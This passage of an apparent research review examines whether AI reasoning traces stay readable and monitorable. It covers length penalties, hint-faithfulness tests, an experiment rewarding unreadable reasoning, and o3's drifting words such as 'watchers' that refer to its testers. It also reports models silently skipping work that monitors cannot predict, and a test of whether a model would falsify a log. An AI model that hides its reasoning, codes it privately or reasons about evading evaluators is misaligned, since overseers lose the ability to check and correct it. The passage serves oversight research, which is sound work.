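| α = 0.1 | 813 tokens, 92% | 2,824 tokens, 92% | 10,893 tokens, 51% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 tokens, 89% | 1,978 tokens, 88% | 9,209 tokens, 53% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 tokens, 82% | 1,719 tokens, 83% | 9,832 tokens, 51% |

The strongest penalty removed 93% of the tokens on school arithmetic but only about a quarter on AIME. Easy problems evidently had the most to spare. The loss of accuracy at that setting suggests that training had also begun to remove something useful, although Arora and Zanette suspect that the model might have adapted better to a slower reduction. (AIME has only 30 questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.)

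In one of the paper's examples, the original model wrote more than a page when asked for 1 + 1, covering apples and blocks, binary numbers, Roman numerals, the axioms of arithmetic and pouring one litre of water into another. After training with α = 0.4, it wrote three sentences, beginning with a plan to "start by identifying the two numbers involved, which are both 1." Training removed the detours but kept the articles, the connectives and even a pointless opening step, which is almost the opposite of telegraphic shortening.

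*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a hard length limit instead of a gradual penalty. The training program cut off each response at 4,000 tokens and gave no reward if the answer had not yet appeared. The researchers then lowered the limit to 3,000 and then 2,000, so that the model could adapt at each stage.

The next table compares three models before and after this treatment. Token counts and accuracy are averages over four sets of math problems. The last column gives the average surprisal of the traces on MATH-500, converted from the perplexity that Hou and colleagues measured with a separate model.

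| Model | Tokens | Accuracy | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 0.96 → 1.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 1.24 → 1.16 |

Surprisal can show whether a model shortened its responses by saying less or by dropping predictable words. On MATH-500, the first model's responses shrank by a factor of 2.9. If the model had kept all the content and dropped only predictable words, surprisal would have risen from 0.93 bits per token to about 2.7, because the same information would have had to fit into about a third of the tokens. Surprisal did not change, which indicates that the model said less in language as redundant as before.

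Hou and colleagues also counted typical phrases per thousand tokens in this model's traces. Expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hold on", declined most. Phrases that announce a check became slightly rarer, and phrases that accompany calculation became slightly more common. The counts were compared only before and after training, so they don't show which phrases declined first.

In one problem, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the model has to find the fewest miles she can walk in February. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the original model spent 453 on understanding the question and 991 on checking its first answer, 40, which was wrong. Most of that checking went over the same case again. The trained model spent 166 tokens on understanding the question. It still wrote "but wait" and checked its work, but it did so by trying a different starting day, which gave the right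 answer, 36.

Average surprisal can hide a few telegraphic lines, and it might hardly change when a word's meaning shifts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used to measure it, also belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the traces, so it might predict their text unusually well. Still, an outside model probably couldn't predict the traces this well if they were written in a systematic private code.

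Shortening also has a limit. Hou and colleagues reduced QwQ-32B's responses on AIME from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss, but beyond a certain point accuracy dropped sharply. Near such a limit, a model has few checks left to cut and must save tokens some other way. It may then start leaving words out of its sentences, as in the fragment "cosine even, sine odd" quoted in the introduction.

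### Why the best length lies in the middle

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested more systematically whether removing redundancy always lowers accuracy, as it should if redundancy protects a model from its own mistakes. The study trained many copies of three small models with different kinds and strengths of length penalty. Across the copies, accuracy typically rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming, but it wasn't universal. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty did as well as its best penalized version or slightly better.

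The researchers asked whether long traces lead a model to the wrong answer or only make its answers less consistent. They sampled many responses to each question and measured mode accuracy and mode leakage. Mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is right. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give an answer other than the most frequent one.

A made-up example with two questions and ten responses to each shows how the measures can part ways:

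| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium traces | 10 right | 2 right, 8 agree on one wrong answer | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Long traces | 6 right, 4 scattered | 4 right, 6 scattered | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The model with long traces finds the right answer to both questions but strays from it more often. The trained models behaved roughly this way. As traces got longer, mode accuracy kept rising even where ordinary accuracy had stopped improving, and leakage rose too.

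So the extra text helps the model work out harder problems, but it also gives the model more opportunities to abandon a good answer. A user who samples many responses and takes the most common one would want longer traces than a user who takes the first. When only one response is sampled, a moderate length penalty can remove text that was making the answer worse.

This study compared lengths and answers but didn't analyse the wording, so it can't establish which passages caused the wandering. The copies differed in their rewards as well as their length. Still, the result fits the prediction that checks are worth keeping only up to a point, since a check can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

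### Shorter traces that disclose more

For oversight, what a model omits under a length penalty matters more than how much it omits. A model trained to be brief might drop the remark that would show an overseer why it chose an answer. In early 2026, two researchers in MATS, a programme that trains people in AI safety research, tested this by training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-4B's output fell to about 15% of its original length.

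They then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions on general subjects, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, and counted a trace as faithful if it used the hint as a reason for that answer. Another language model judged the traces. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps.

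The MATS researchers say this contradicts Arora and Zanette, who they say found that a length penalty makes traces less faithful. The first version of Arora and Zanette's paper, from February 2025, doesn't test faithfulness or make that claim. The MATS researchers describe a test that searches each trace for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". When they ran such a search on Arora and Zanette's models, their results matched the published ones, within the margin of error, for all but one model.

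Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of disclosure. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B but that it should reason independently, and then picks B. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but the MATS judge does not, because the trace denies the influence that the model's switch to B suggests. A long trace also has more room to mention the professor. On the same models, the judge's stricter measure rose as the penalty increased. That measure is better for an overseer, who needs to know what the answer depended on. But the rates also changed considerably with the position of the hint in the prompt, so neither measure gives a stable figure for how faithful a model is.

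The penalty may have increased faithfulness partly by making short traces more common, since these were more faithful to begin with. To measure this effect, the MATS researchers calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its traces had had the trained model's lengths. This left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most strongly penalized version. Traces of equal length were more faithful after training than before, and the researchers don't know why.

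Some of the increase may also come from a change in which cases are counted. A model with low confidence in its answer sometimes switches by chance. The hint didn't cause that switch, so the trace has no influence to disclose, but the test still counts it as unfaithful. If 60 of 100 switches mention the hint as a reason, the rate is 60%. If training removed 20 of the chance switches by making the model's answers more stable, the rate would rise to 75% without any change in disclosure. A second test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers showed the original and penalized models the same traces, written by the original, and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. The penalized model answered yes more often.

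The penalty may also have made the models work less carefully. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. Before training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94 times out of 100. After training, it was right 84 times out of 100, though with so few attempts the difference is only suggestive. In half of the failures after training, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors. When told to go step by step, it returned to the word-by-word method, so it could still use that method but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

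In the second example, the researchers asked the model to move one function out of a class and return the complete program. The most compressed version often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the functions that came after it. When the researchers rearranged the program so that a later function also needed editing, the model wrote out all of it. It was saving tokens by leaving out code that didn't need editing. A monitoring model that read the traces could not predict the omission.

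The same kind of penalty made one influence on the model more visible but left another behaviour undisclosed. The multiple-choice test checks for something that a model can state in a short sentence. A model that skips work leaves no such sentence in its trace, and a trace with fewer steps gives a monitor less to compare with the result.

### Rewarding a model for being unreadable

None of these runs produced a private code, but none was designed to elicit one. In an experiment that was, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 competition problems and rewarded it for right answers and for reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, rated how illegible each trace was on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary algebraic solution scored 0, a similar solution in English without vowels scored 0.41, and random characters scored 1. The researcher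 also told Qwen in its instructions that its reasoning could be weird and that nobody would see it.

The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or roughly 4 million attempts and a billion tokens. In none of them did the model find reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. What happened depended on the reward:

- With a weak rater, the model wrote a long stretch of gibberish and then solved the problem in plain English. The rater gave the whole text a high score.
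- With a stronger rater, which first picked out the lines that looked most like mathematics and judged those, the model settled on filler such as "We using the we utilize these", much the same for every problem. Its accuracy stayed close to what it achieved with no trace.
- With only a weak incentive to be unreadable, it went on writing ordinary mathematics and repeated its last line many times over, which partly fooled the rater.

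This fits the idea that a private code is hard to reach by trial and error. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a useful code requires three changes at once, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. In 4.1 million attempts, the chance of it appearing even once is about 0.4%. If two changes were enough, it would appear about four times, and training would have to build on those few successes. Ordinary outcome rewards make the search harder still because they give no credit for being unreadable.

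Gradual change could avoid the need for such luck, and the researcher tried to encourage it by scoring illegibility on a sliding scale. But a remark about pleasant weather scored 0.41, the same as the solution without vowels, so the reward could not steer the model towards text that still contained the mathematics. A tiny model may also be unable to reason in vowelless English even if it can write some. The researcher tried few training settings and warned that larger models might do better.

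That warning should be taken seriously because GPT-5.4 could use plain language to plan a compact code in the game with the cube-shaped alien. The small model's failure is good evidence that blind search doesn't easily produce codes, but weak evidence about models that can design one deliberately.

### The cost of being easy to check

Pushing in the other direction, towards text that a reader can verify, also has a drawback. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in prover–verifier games. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school arithmetic problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, classified them as right or wrong. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were right when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and started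 another round.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people who had little time to check the helpful solutions judged them more accurately. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to be right, its solutions became harder for people to check. The prover trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as that one, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

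This loss in performance is far larger than the one DeepSeek reported for its language-consistency reward, but the training also demanded more. DeepSeek's reward depended only on whether the words belonged to one language. The prover had to satisfy a weak verifier that was learning to expect deception, and it earned less for a correct solution that the verifier couldn't follow. It also had no separate reasoning trace, so all its working was in the solution. A present-day reasoning model could lose less performance by reasoning freely in its trace and then writing a clear solution, but then the training would put no pressure on the trace to be clear.

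The small Qwen model in the illegibility experiment lost nearly all the benefit of its trace when it gave up readable language, while the prover lost about half of its potential gain when it made solutions easy to check. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. But a model trained only for right answers would lose accuracy by moving far toward either unreadable language or easily checked solutions, which may help explain why such models so often stay in rambling, imperfect English.

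## Outside studies of released models' traces

The training runs on length and readability mostly used small models. Released models are larger and have had far more training, so their traces are a better guide to what optimization does in practice. Many commercial models show users only a summary of the trace, so independent studies rely mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even with these models, outsiders seldom know exactly which rewards shaped the traces.

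### Gibberish before a clean answer

Arun Jose rated the legibility of 14 models' traces in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). To test DeepSeek-R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and made them harder by removing the multiple-choice options. The model answered each question three times. GPT-4o then graded the traces, giving higher scores to those that were harder to follow.

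R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ-32B 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's traces averaged about 3.3. Claude models were more legible. The worst passages were far stranger than telegraphic English. One R1 trace on a chemistry question included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The final answers after such passages were still coherent. Jose also found that larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, and that illegibility rose with the difficulty of the question. That would be bad for oversight, because a model most needs to write its reasoning down on hard tasks.

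Jose tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. The illegible text may have helped, but the cut also removed everything after it. Suppose a trace of 5,000 tokens turns to gibberish at token 3,000 and returns to ordinary algebra at token 3,500. Cutting it at token 3,000 removes 500 tokens of gibberish and 1,500 tokens of algebra, and the loss of the algebra could explain the whole drop. A fairer test would replace only the illegible passage, or cut legible traces at the same point for comparison.

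Another researcher avoided this problem by giving QwQ-32B complete traces and sampling several answers from each. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after the researcher controlled for length. Longer traces were apparently both less legible and more useful.

### The same model on another server

R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, so they pay a hosting company to run it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies, and it sent the R1 requests to a host called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 often and found its traces fluent, even on hard questions. But some hosts set the model up badly, and it then lapsed into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of tokens that looked almost random.

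In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita.

| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Jose had earlier noticed that some hosts returned legible traces, but had set those hosts aside because they were labelled as storing the model's weights at reduced precision. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same reduced precision, so precision can't explain the difference.

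The accuracy figures suggest that the fault was Targon's. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer. On the questions where Targon's traces were worst, its answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Part of this gap may be luck, since a second attempt tends to look better on questions chosen because the first went badly. But Novita's R1 also made fewer errors over the whole set, which selection can't explain. Neither host's R1 can be compared with an official version, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

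A hosting fault could also have produced some of the study's other patterns. If a fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the model at each token, it would derail 18% of traces with 2,000 tokens and 63% of traces with 10,000. Harder questions usually lead to longer traces, so their traces would look less legible even if difficulty itself had no effect. The fault might also explain why R1 scored almost as badly as R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to be more readable. It is less clear why the final answers stayed coherent, but they may have been short enough to avoid the fault.

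Jose found the rerun convincing and replied that the paper doesn't support some of its claims with good evidence. Jose wrote that the right precaution would have been to check each host's accuracy first, and acknowledged that GPT-4o had given some high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible text, and thinks, without much confidence, that the results for the Qwen family, which includes QwQ, depend less on the host.

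Jose also argues that illegible reasoning could help a model without being the best reasoning available to it. An overseer should worry about any text that the model can use and people can't, even if plain English would work better. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy. On many individual questions, legible traces were more accurate or less accurate than illegible ones, but these differences largely cancelled out. If that result holds with a sound host, an outcome reward would do little to push traces systematically towards or away from legibility.

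Emmons and colleagues had already found R1's traces almost perfectly legible. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade traces on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, including questions from GPQA, and converted the grades to percentages.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

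No trace scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader mostly objected to circular or convoluted arguments and to R1's occasional switches into Chinese.

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly, so they would exclude gibberish that leads to wrong answers. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because 18 of the 60 worst traces in Jose's data ended in a right or partly right answer. Those 18 were about a tenth of all traces with such answers. If R1 normally wrote like that, Emmons and colleagues should have seen some of it.

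Legibility scores also depend on the grader. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Different graders gave inconsistent scores, and some may have been penalizing Chinese words that made sense in context. Such scores can be used to choose traces for a person to read, but they aren't enough by themselves to distinguish a private code from a change of language or a broken server.

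Claude's better scores are weak evidence about the effects of outcome rewards alone. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly graded Claude's traces during training several times. That grading could have made the traces more readable.

### Abbreviations that cost more than the words

DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, is a better place to look for compression. DeepSeek reports training it with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. In 2026 an independent researcher read its traces on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model was very unlikely to have seen the same ones in training.

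V3.2 wrote mostly complete sentences near the start of a trace, but later it began to leave out verbs and spaces. Forms of "to be" became rarer, and the model more often wrote lists as "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4". This happened whether the program always chose the most probable token or sampled more freely. The model also invented short names for the animals, and a Chinese word sometimes appeared in an English sentence.

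The researcher counted the tokens to check whether this was the start of a new language that packs more meaning into each token.

| Full name | Letters | Tokens | Short name | Letters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | Dg | 2 | 2 |
| Fish | 4 | 1 | Fs | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | Ct | 2 | 1 |
| Bird | 4 | 1 | Bd | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | | 8 | 6 |

The short names save 43% of the letters but take 50% more tokens. The model also needs tokens to define them. Since words can split into tokens differently in running text, the researcher took a longer passage of shorthand and restored the full words. The shorthand took 92 tokens and the full version 89.

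A length penalty counts tokens, so it would slightly discourage these abbreviations. They make sense for people, who have to write or type every letter, and they made sense for the models in the game with the cube-shaped alien, where the limit applied to characters. V3.2 most likely learned the style of hurried working from human notes and reproduces the abbreviations as part of it.

The stray Chinese supports this explanation. Most of it was ordinary, such as the word for "at least", but in a few places the characters made no sense until the researcher replaced one with another that sounds the same. In one trace the model wrote 也不知到 where it should have written 也不知道, roughly "also don't know". The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing from a list of characters, so this is an easy mistake. The model probably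 picked it up from text that people had typed. If training had produced a code for efficiency, there would be no reason for that code to contain people's typing errors.

The reward for using one language may be too weak to remove every Chinese word. If V3.2's version works like R1's, one Chinese word in a trace of 1,000 words lowers the reward by only 0.001.

The token counts are strong evidence that the abbreviations aren't an efficient code, but they don't show that the length penalty had no effect. Dropping "is" saves a token, so the penalty could have made the model use human shorthand more often, including abbreviations that waste tokens. Testing this would require traces from before and after training with the penalty. The change within a trace isn't enough, because the model's weights stay the same throughout. The model may just be continuing in the style of its own recent text.

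The researcher also read hundreds of traces from other open models and had the impression that they, too, were imitating human shorthand, but the detailed evidence comes from one model and one type of puzzle. Even shorthand learned from humans may be hard for people to read, since many people can't decipher a colleague's private notes, or even their own after a few months. The researcher also acknowledges that the analysis doesn't rule out language drift, which can happen without saving any tokens. The strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3, for instance, doesn't look like human shorthand.

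### A small test of token variety

If training packed more information into each token, the tokens in a trace should become more varied. Another independent researcher tested this on Qwen3 models by counting how often each token appeared and calculating the entropy of those frequencies, ignoring token order.

Strong compression should raise the entropy per token, because an efficient code uses its symbols more evenly. Even just dropping words like "the" would raise it a little. If a text has an entropy of 9 bits per token and "the" makes up 5% of its tokens, removing every "the" would raise the entropy to about 9.2 bits, because the remaining tokens are more evenly distributed.

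The test instead found that traces from a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than traces from a version trained only to follow instructions, which the researcher asked to think before answering. In another comparison, traces from Qwen3-8B had lower entropy than ordinary answers, traces written on request, and text from the model before its later training. By this measure, reinforcement learning seems to have made the wording more repetitive.

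The researcher considers this weak evidence, with good reason. Counting tokens without regard to context gives only an upper limit on the information they carry. A model that had memorised the Bible could predict every word of it, but its recitation could still have high entropy by this count. The upper limit was lower for the traces, but the actual information per token could still have been higher. For example, if ordinary text had a limit of 9 bits per token and carried 3, a trace with a limit of 8.3 could carry 4.

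Ordinary answers may also have high entropy for reasons unrelated to density, such as varied adjectives that make them pleasant to read. Reinforcement learning might remove this variety first and compress the reasoning afterwards, in which case entropy would follow a J-shaped curve, falling early in training and rising later. To check, the researcher needed versions of one model saved throughout a long training run, but couldn't find any and couldn't afford to train a model.

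Surprisal in context is a better measure, and it hardly changed when Hou and colleagues trained models to write shorter traces. That makes the Qwen3 result more credible evidence that current models aren't using a dense code.

### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

An overseer needs a trace to have readable sentences and no missing steps between them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) therefore tested whether weaker models could use the traces of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from American law school admission tests. They then gave a small model, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer openings of a successful trace and had it finish the problem from each one.

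Their main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all these openings. Suppose a small model is right 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each trace from one model. The score is 67.5%. If the figures for another model are 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the small model does equally well with the full traces, but the score is only 40% because the traces help very little until they are nearly complete.

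The table gives accuracy and ranks for seven of the 12 models. The researchers measured repetition by counting sentences that meant nearly the same thing as an earlier sentence.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank for little repetition | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
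| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. Their evidence is stronger for efficiency than for accuracy. Longer traces tended to help the small models more, with a correlation of +0.68. Accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of only −0.39, and two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2 and R1, ranked first and third for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B combines high accuracy with traces that are hard to use, but that doesn't mean capable models in general must produce such traces.

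The ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers adjusted for trace length, so length alone doesn't explain it. A long trace might also help merely because it states the answer early and then rechecks it, which would let the small model copy the answer. To rule this out, the researchers recalculated the scores using only openings in which the right answer had not yet appeared. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with the originals.

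GPT-OSS-120B's low rank probably comes from missing steps rather than strange wording. Emmons and colleagues gave it almost full marks for legibility but slightly lower marks for coverage, and their grader noted cases where the derivation of the answer was missing. A model with a billion parameters may need every step, including those a more capable reader could fill in.

The next experiment was closer to oversight. Small models judged whether complete traces were right or wrong, including some in which a larger model had planted an error. In mathematics, the monitors were more accurate on traces from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was about 0.9. On the law school puzzles, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On GPQA, it had no clear benefit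 after controlling for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

Planted errors also made some models look easier to monitor than they were. The F1 score combines precision with the share of errors caught, and 1 is perfect. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the F1 score on GPT-OSS-120B's traces was 0.83 for planted errors but 0.47 for the model's own. For R1, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The models' own errors came from problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, so those questions were also harder. Even so, R1's longer, more repetitive traces seem to have given the monitor more to check.

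All the readers in these experiments were language models. The results are also correlations among 12 models that differ in many ways, so deliberately adding steps to GPT-OSS-120B's traces might not make the model easier to monitor. The researchers also found that transfer utility was almost unrelated to the scores of reward models, which developers often use in training to predict how good a response is. Training with those reward models would therefore do little to keep the steps that a weaker reader needs.

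Developers may be able to reward such steps directly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used several models as listeners during training, then applied the legibility test from Emmons and colleagues. Training only for correct answers lowered the average score to 2.1 points below the original model's, while training with listeners kept it high, at 94.1 out of 100. These differences are small, and the test doesn't penalize missing steps, so it is unclear whether a weak monitor would catch more errors in the traces written for listeners.

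## What developers report about their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read every trace their models write, including traces from versions saved partway through training. Outsiders mostly see summaries and the examples the companies publish. Developers can therefore describe how wording changes during training, which studies of finished models can't do, but outsiders can't check how typical the published examples are. Invited testers get only brief access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had two days with Astra's visible traces and no access to those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

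### The vocabulary of o3

Reasoning traces from o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a study of deceptive behaviour, Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appeared in the traces and in general web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. At that ratio, a word that appears once in ten million words on the web would appear six times in every 1,000 words of a trace. The odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in the tests for deception, so they weren't just a reaction to suspicious scenarios.

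A frequency count easily finds "overshadow" because people seldom write it, but it works less well for ordinary words that have taken on a new meaning. OpenAI described several such words in a March 2026 post by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on "metagaming", their term for reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors outside the task's scenario. They studied versions of o3 saved during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and measured how often "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario.

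Early versions rarely used these words, but later ones used them more, and increasingly to mean whoever was judging or observing the model. In a story about a factory with bad safety records, for example, "the watchers" could be the factory's inspectors or the people testing the model. A reader who assumed it meant the inspectors would miss any reasoning about the testers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only through extensive manual review, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out at once.

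METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its tests to other groups, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. The word appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in some of OpenAI's tests, and across five tests it was more common than "OpenAI". A name that covers more cases gives the reader less information without making the text any shorter. For example, if "Redwood" could mean any of eight organisations with equal probability, a reader would need another 3 bits of information to know which one.

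Pressure to be brief doesn't seem to explain these changes. In a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the traces stayed about the same length. Some published excerpts do look telegraphic, though. The sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation" both leaves out an article and gives "vantage" a meaning it doesn't have in English.

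### Is drift the default?

Schoen has argued in online discussions that outcome rewards cause significant drift in meaning unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen treats the strings of repeated words as a separate problem. Traces from before o3's safety training largely lack them, and Schoen attributes most of them to that training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on example traces. If so, safety training raised the formal redundancy of the traces and made them less legible. But one of the excerpts from before safety training already contains the phrase "makes illusions", so safety training can't have introduced that word.

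Two other researchers think o3 is an outlier: nostalgebraist, who reran Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1, and 1a3orn, who counted the tokens in DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand. Nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families and found none as strange as o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Both researchers attribute much of the other models' clarity to the training that comes before reinforcement learning. Developers usually have a model imitate example traces first, and if those examples are clear, reinforcement learning may put little pressure on the model to write differently.

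1a3orn also suspects that OpenAI trained later models on o3's traces, which would explain why excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd words. At first 1a3orn thought the published examples might be extremely selective, perhaps one trace in 1,000, but withdrew this estimate after seeing the word counts.

The table gives predictions that follow from each position, for experiments that a developer could run.

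| Experiment | If drift is the default | If o3 is an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Start from clear traces, reward only right answers and let no grader see the trace | Meanings shift as training goes on | Traces stay close to the starting style |
| Start one copy from clear traces and another from o3's, then train both the same way | Both drift | Only the second is strange |
| Continue the same training for much longer | Drift keeps growing | Little changes, if the start was good |
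| Remove o3's traces from the starting data of a new OpenAI model | New odd meanings appear | The oddness fades, possibly with better results |

Apart from o3, the best evidence for Schoen's side is R1-Zero, whose traces became hard to read under a reward that depended almost entirely on the answer. Nostalgebraist replies that they are still much more legible than o3's. The many legible models from other companies are evidence for the opposite view, but Schoen points out that outsiders don't know what pressure those companies put on their traces. Nostalgebraist objects that this could explain away any legible model. That explanation also assumes that such pressure keeps traces legible, but by Schoen's own account OpenAI's training on traces made o3 harder to read.

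Part of the disagreement is about what to look for. Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn judge mainly by how strange a trace looks, while Schoen is concerned with changes in meaning, which can leave every sentence looking normal. If OpenAI's staff needed a long manual search to notice "scoreboard", other people could easily read hundreds of Gemini or Qwen traces and miss something similar. The fact that other models' traces look normal is therefore weak evidence against drift in meaning, though it is good evidence that o3's level of oddity isn't inevitable. 1a3orn is right that jargon such as "watchers" falls far short of a new language, but a single word can still cause a monitor to misread a trace.

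The o3 data are good evidence that meanings shifted during one large training run, but they don't show whether clearer starting traces would have prevented the shift. Sullivan and Koller's theorem doesn't answer that question either, because it shows only that unlimited drift is possible under an outcome reward, not that it is likely.

### Foreign scripts and illegible stretches

OpenAI published the results of Apollo's tests on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from 2026. In the model's reasoning, 0.55% of the tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two.

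The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a monitor that could read the languages could probably follow them. They were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. This pattern looks more like weakening control over wording than like compression. If the model switched languages to fit more meaning into each token, the switches should be most common where it writes economically, not in loops, where it wastes the most tokens.

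The measure identifies foreign words by their script, so it would miss a French word in an English sentence. Apollo's tests place models in situations where they might deceive people or sabotage work, so the share of foreign words in everyday programming may be different.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also produced some illegible reasoning in a few long training environments. (An environment is a task plus the tools and scoring used to train a model on it.) Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, so they count as one case. Long tasks might be worse because a rare slip has more chances to derail the text, and the model then keeps reading its own odd wording. Models also have less to imitate, since people have written few examples of reasoning that runs to hundreds of pages. These problems suggest that tests on short questions could make traces look more reliable than they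 are, though they don't suggest that outcome rewards make traces illegible everywhere.

### Why GPT-6 Astra writes less

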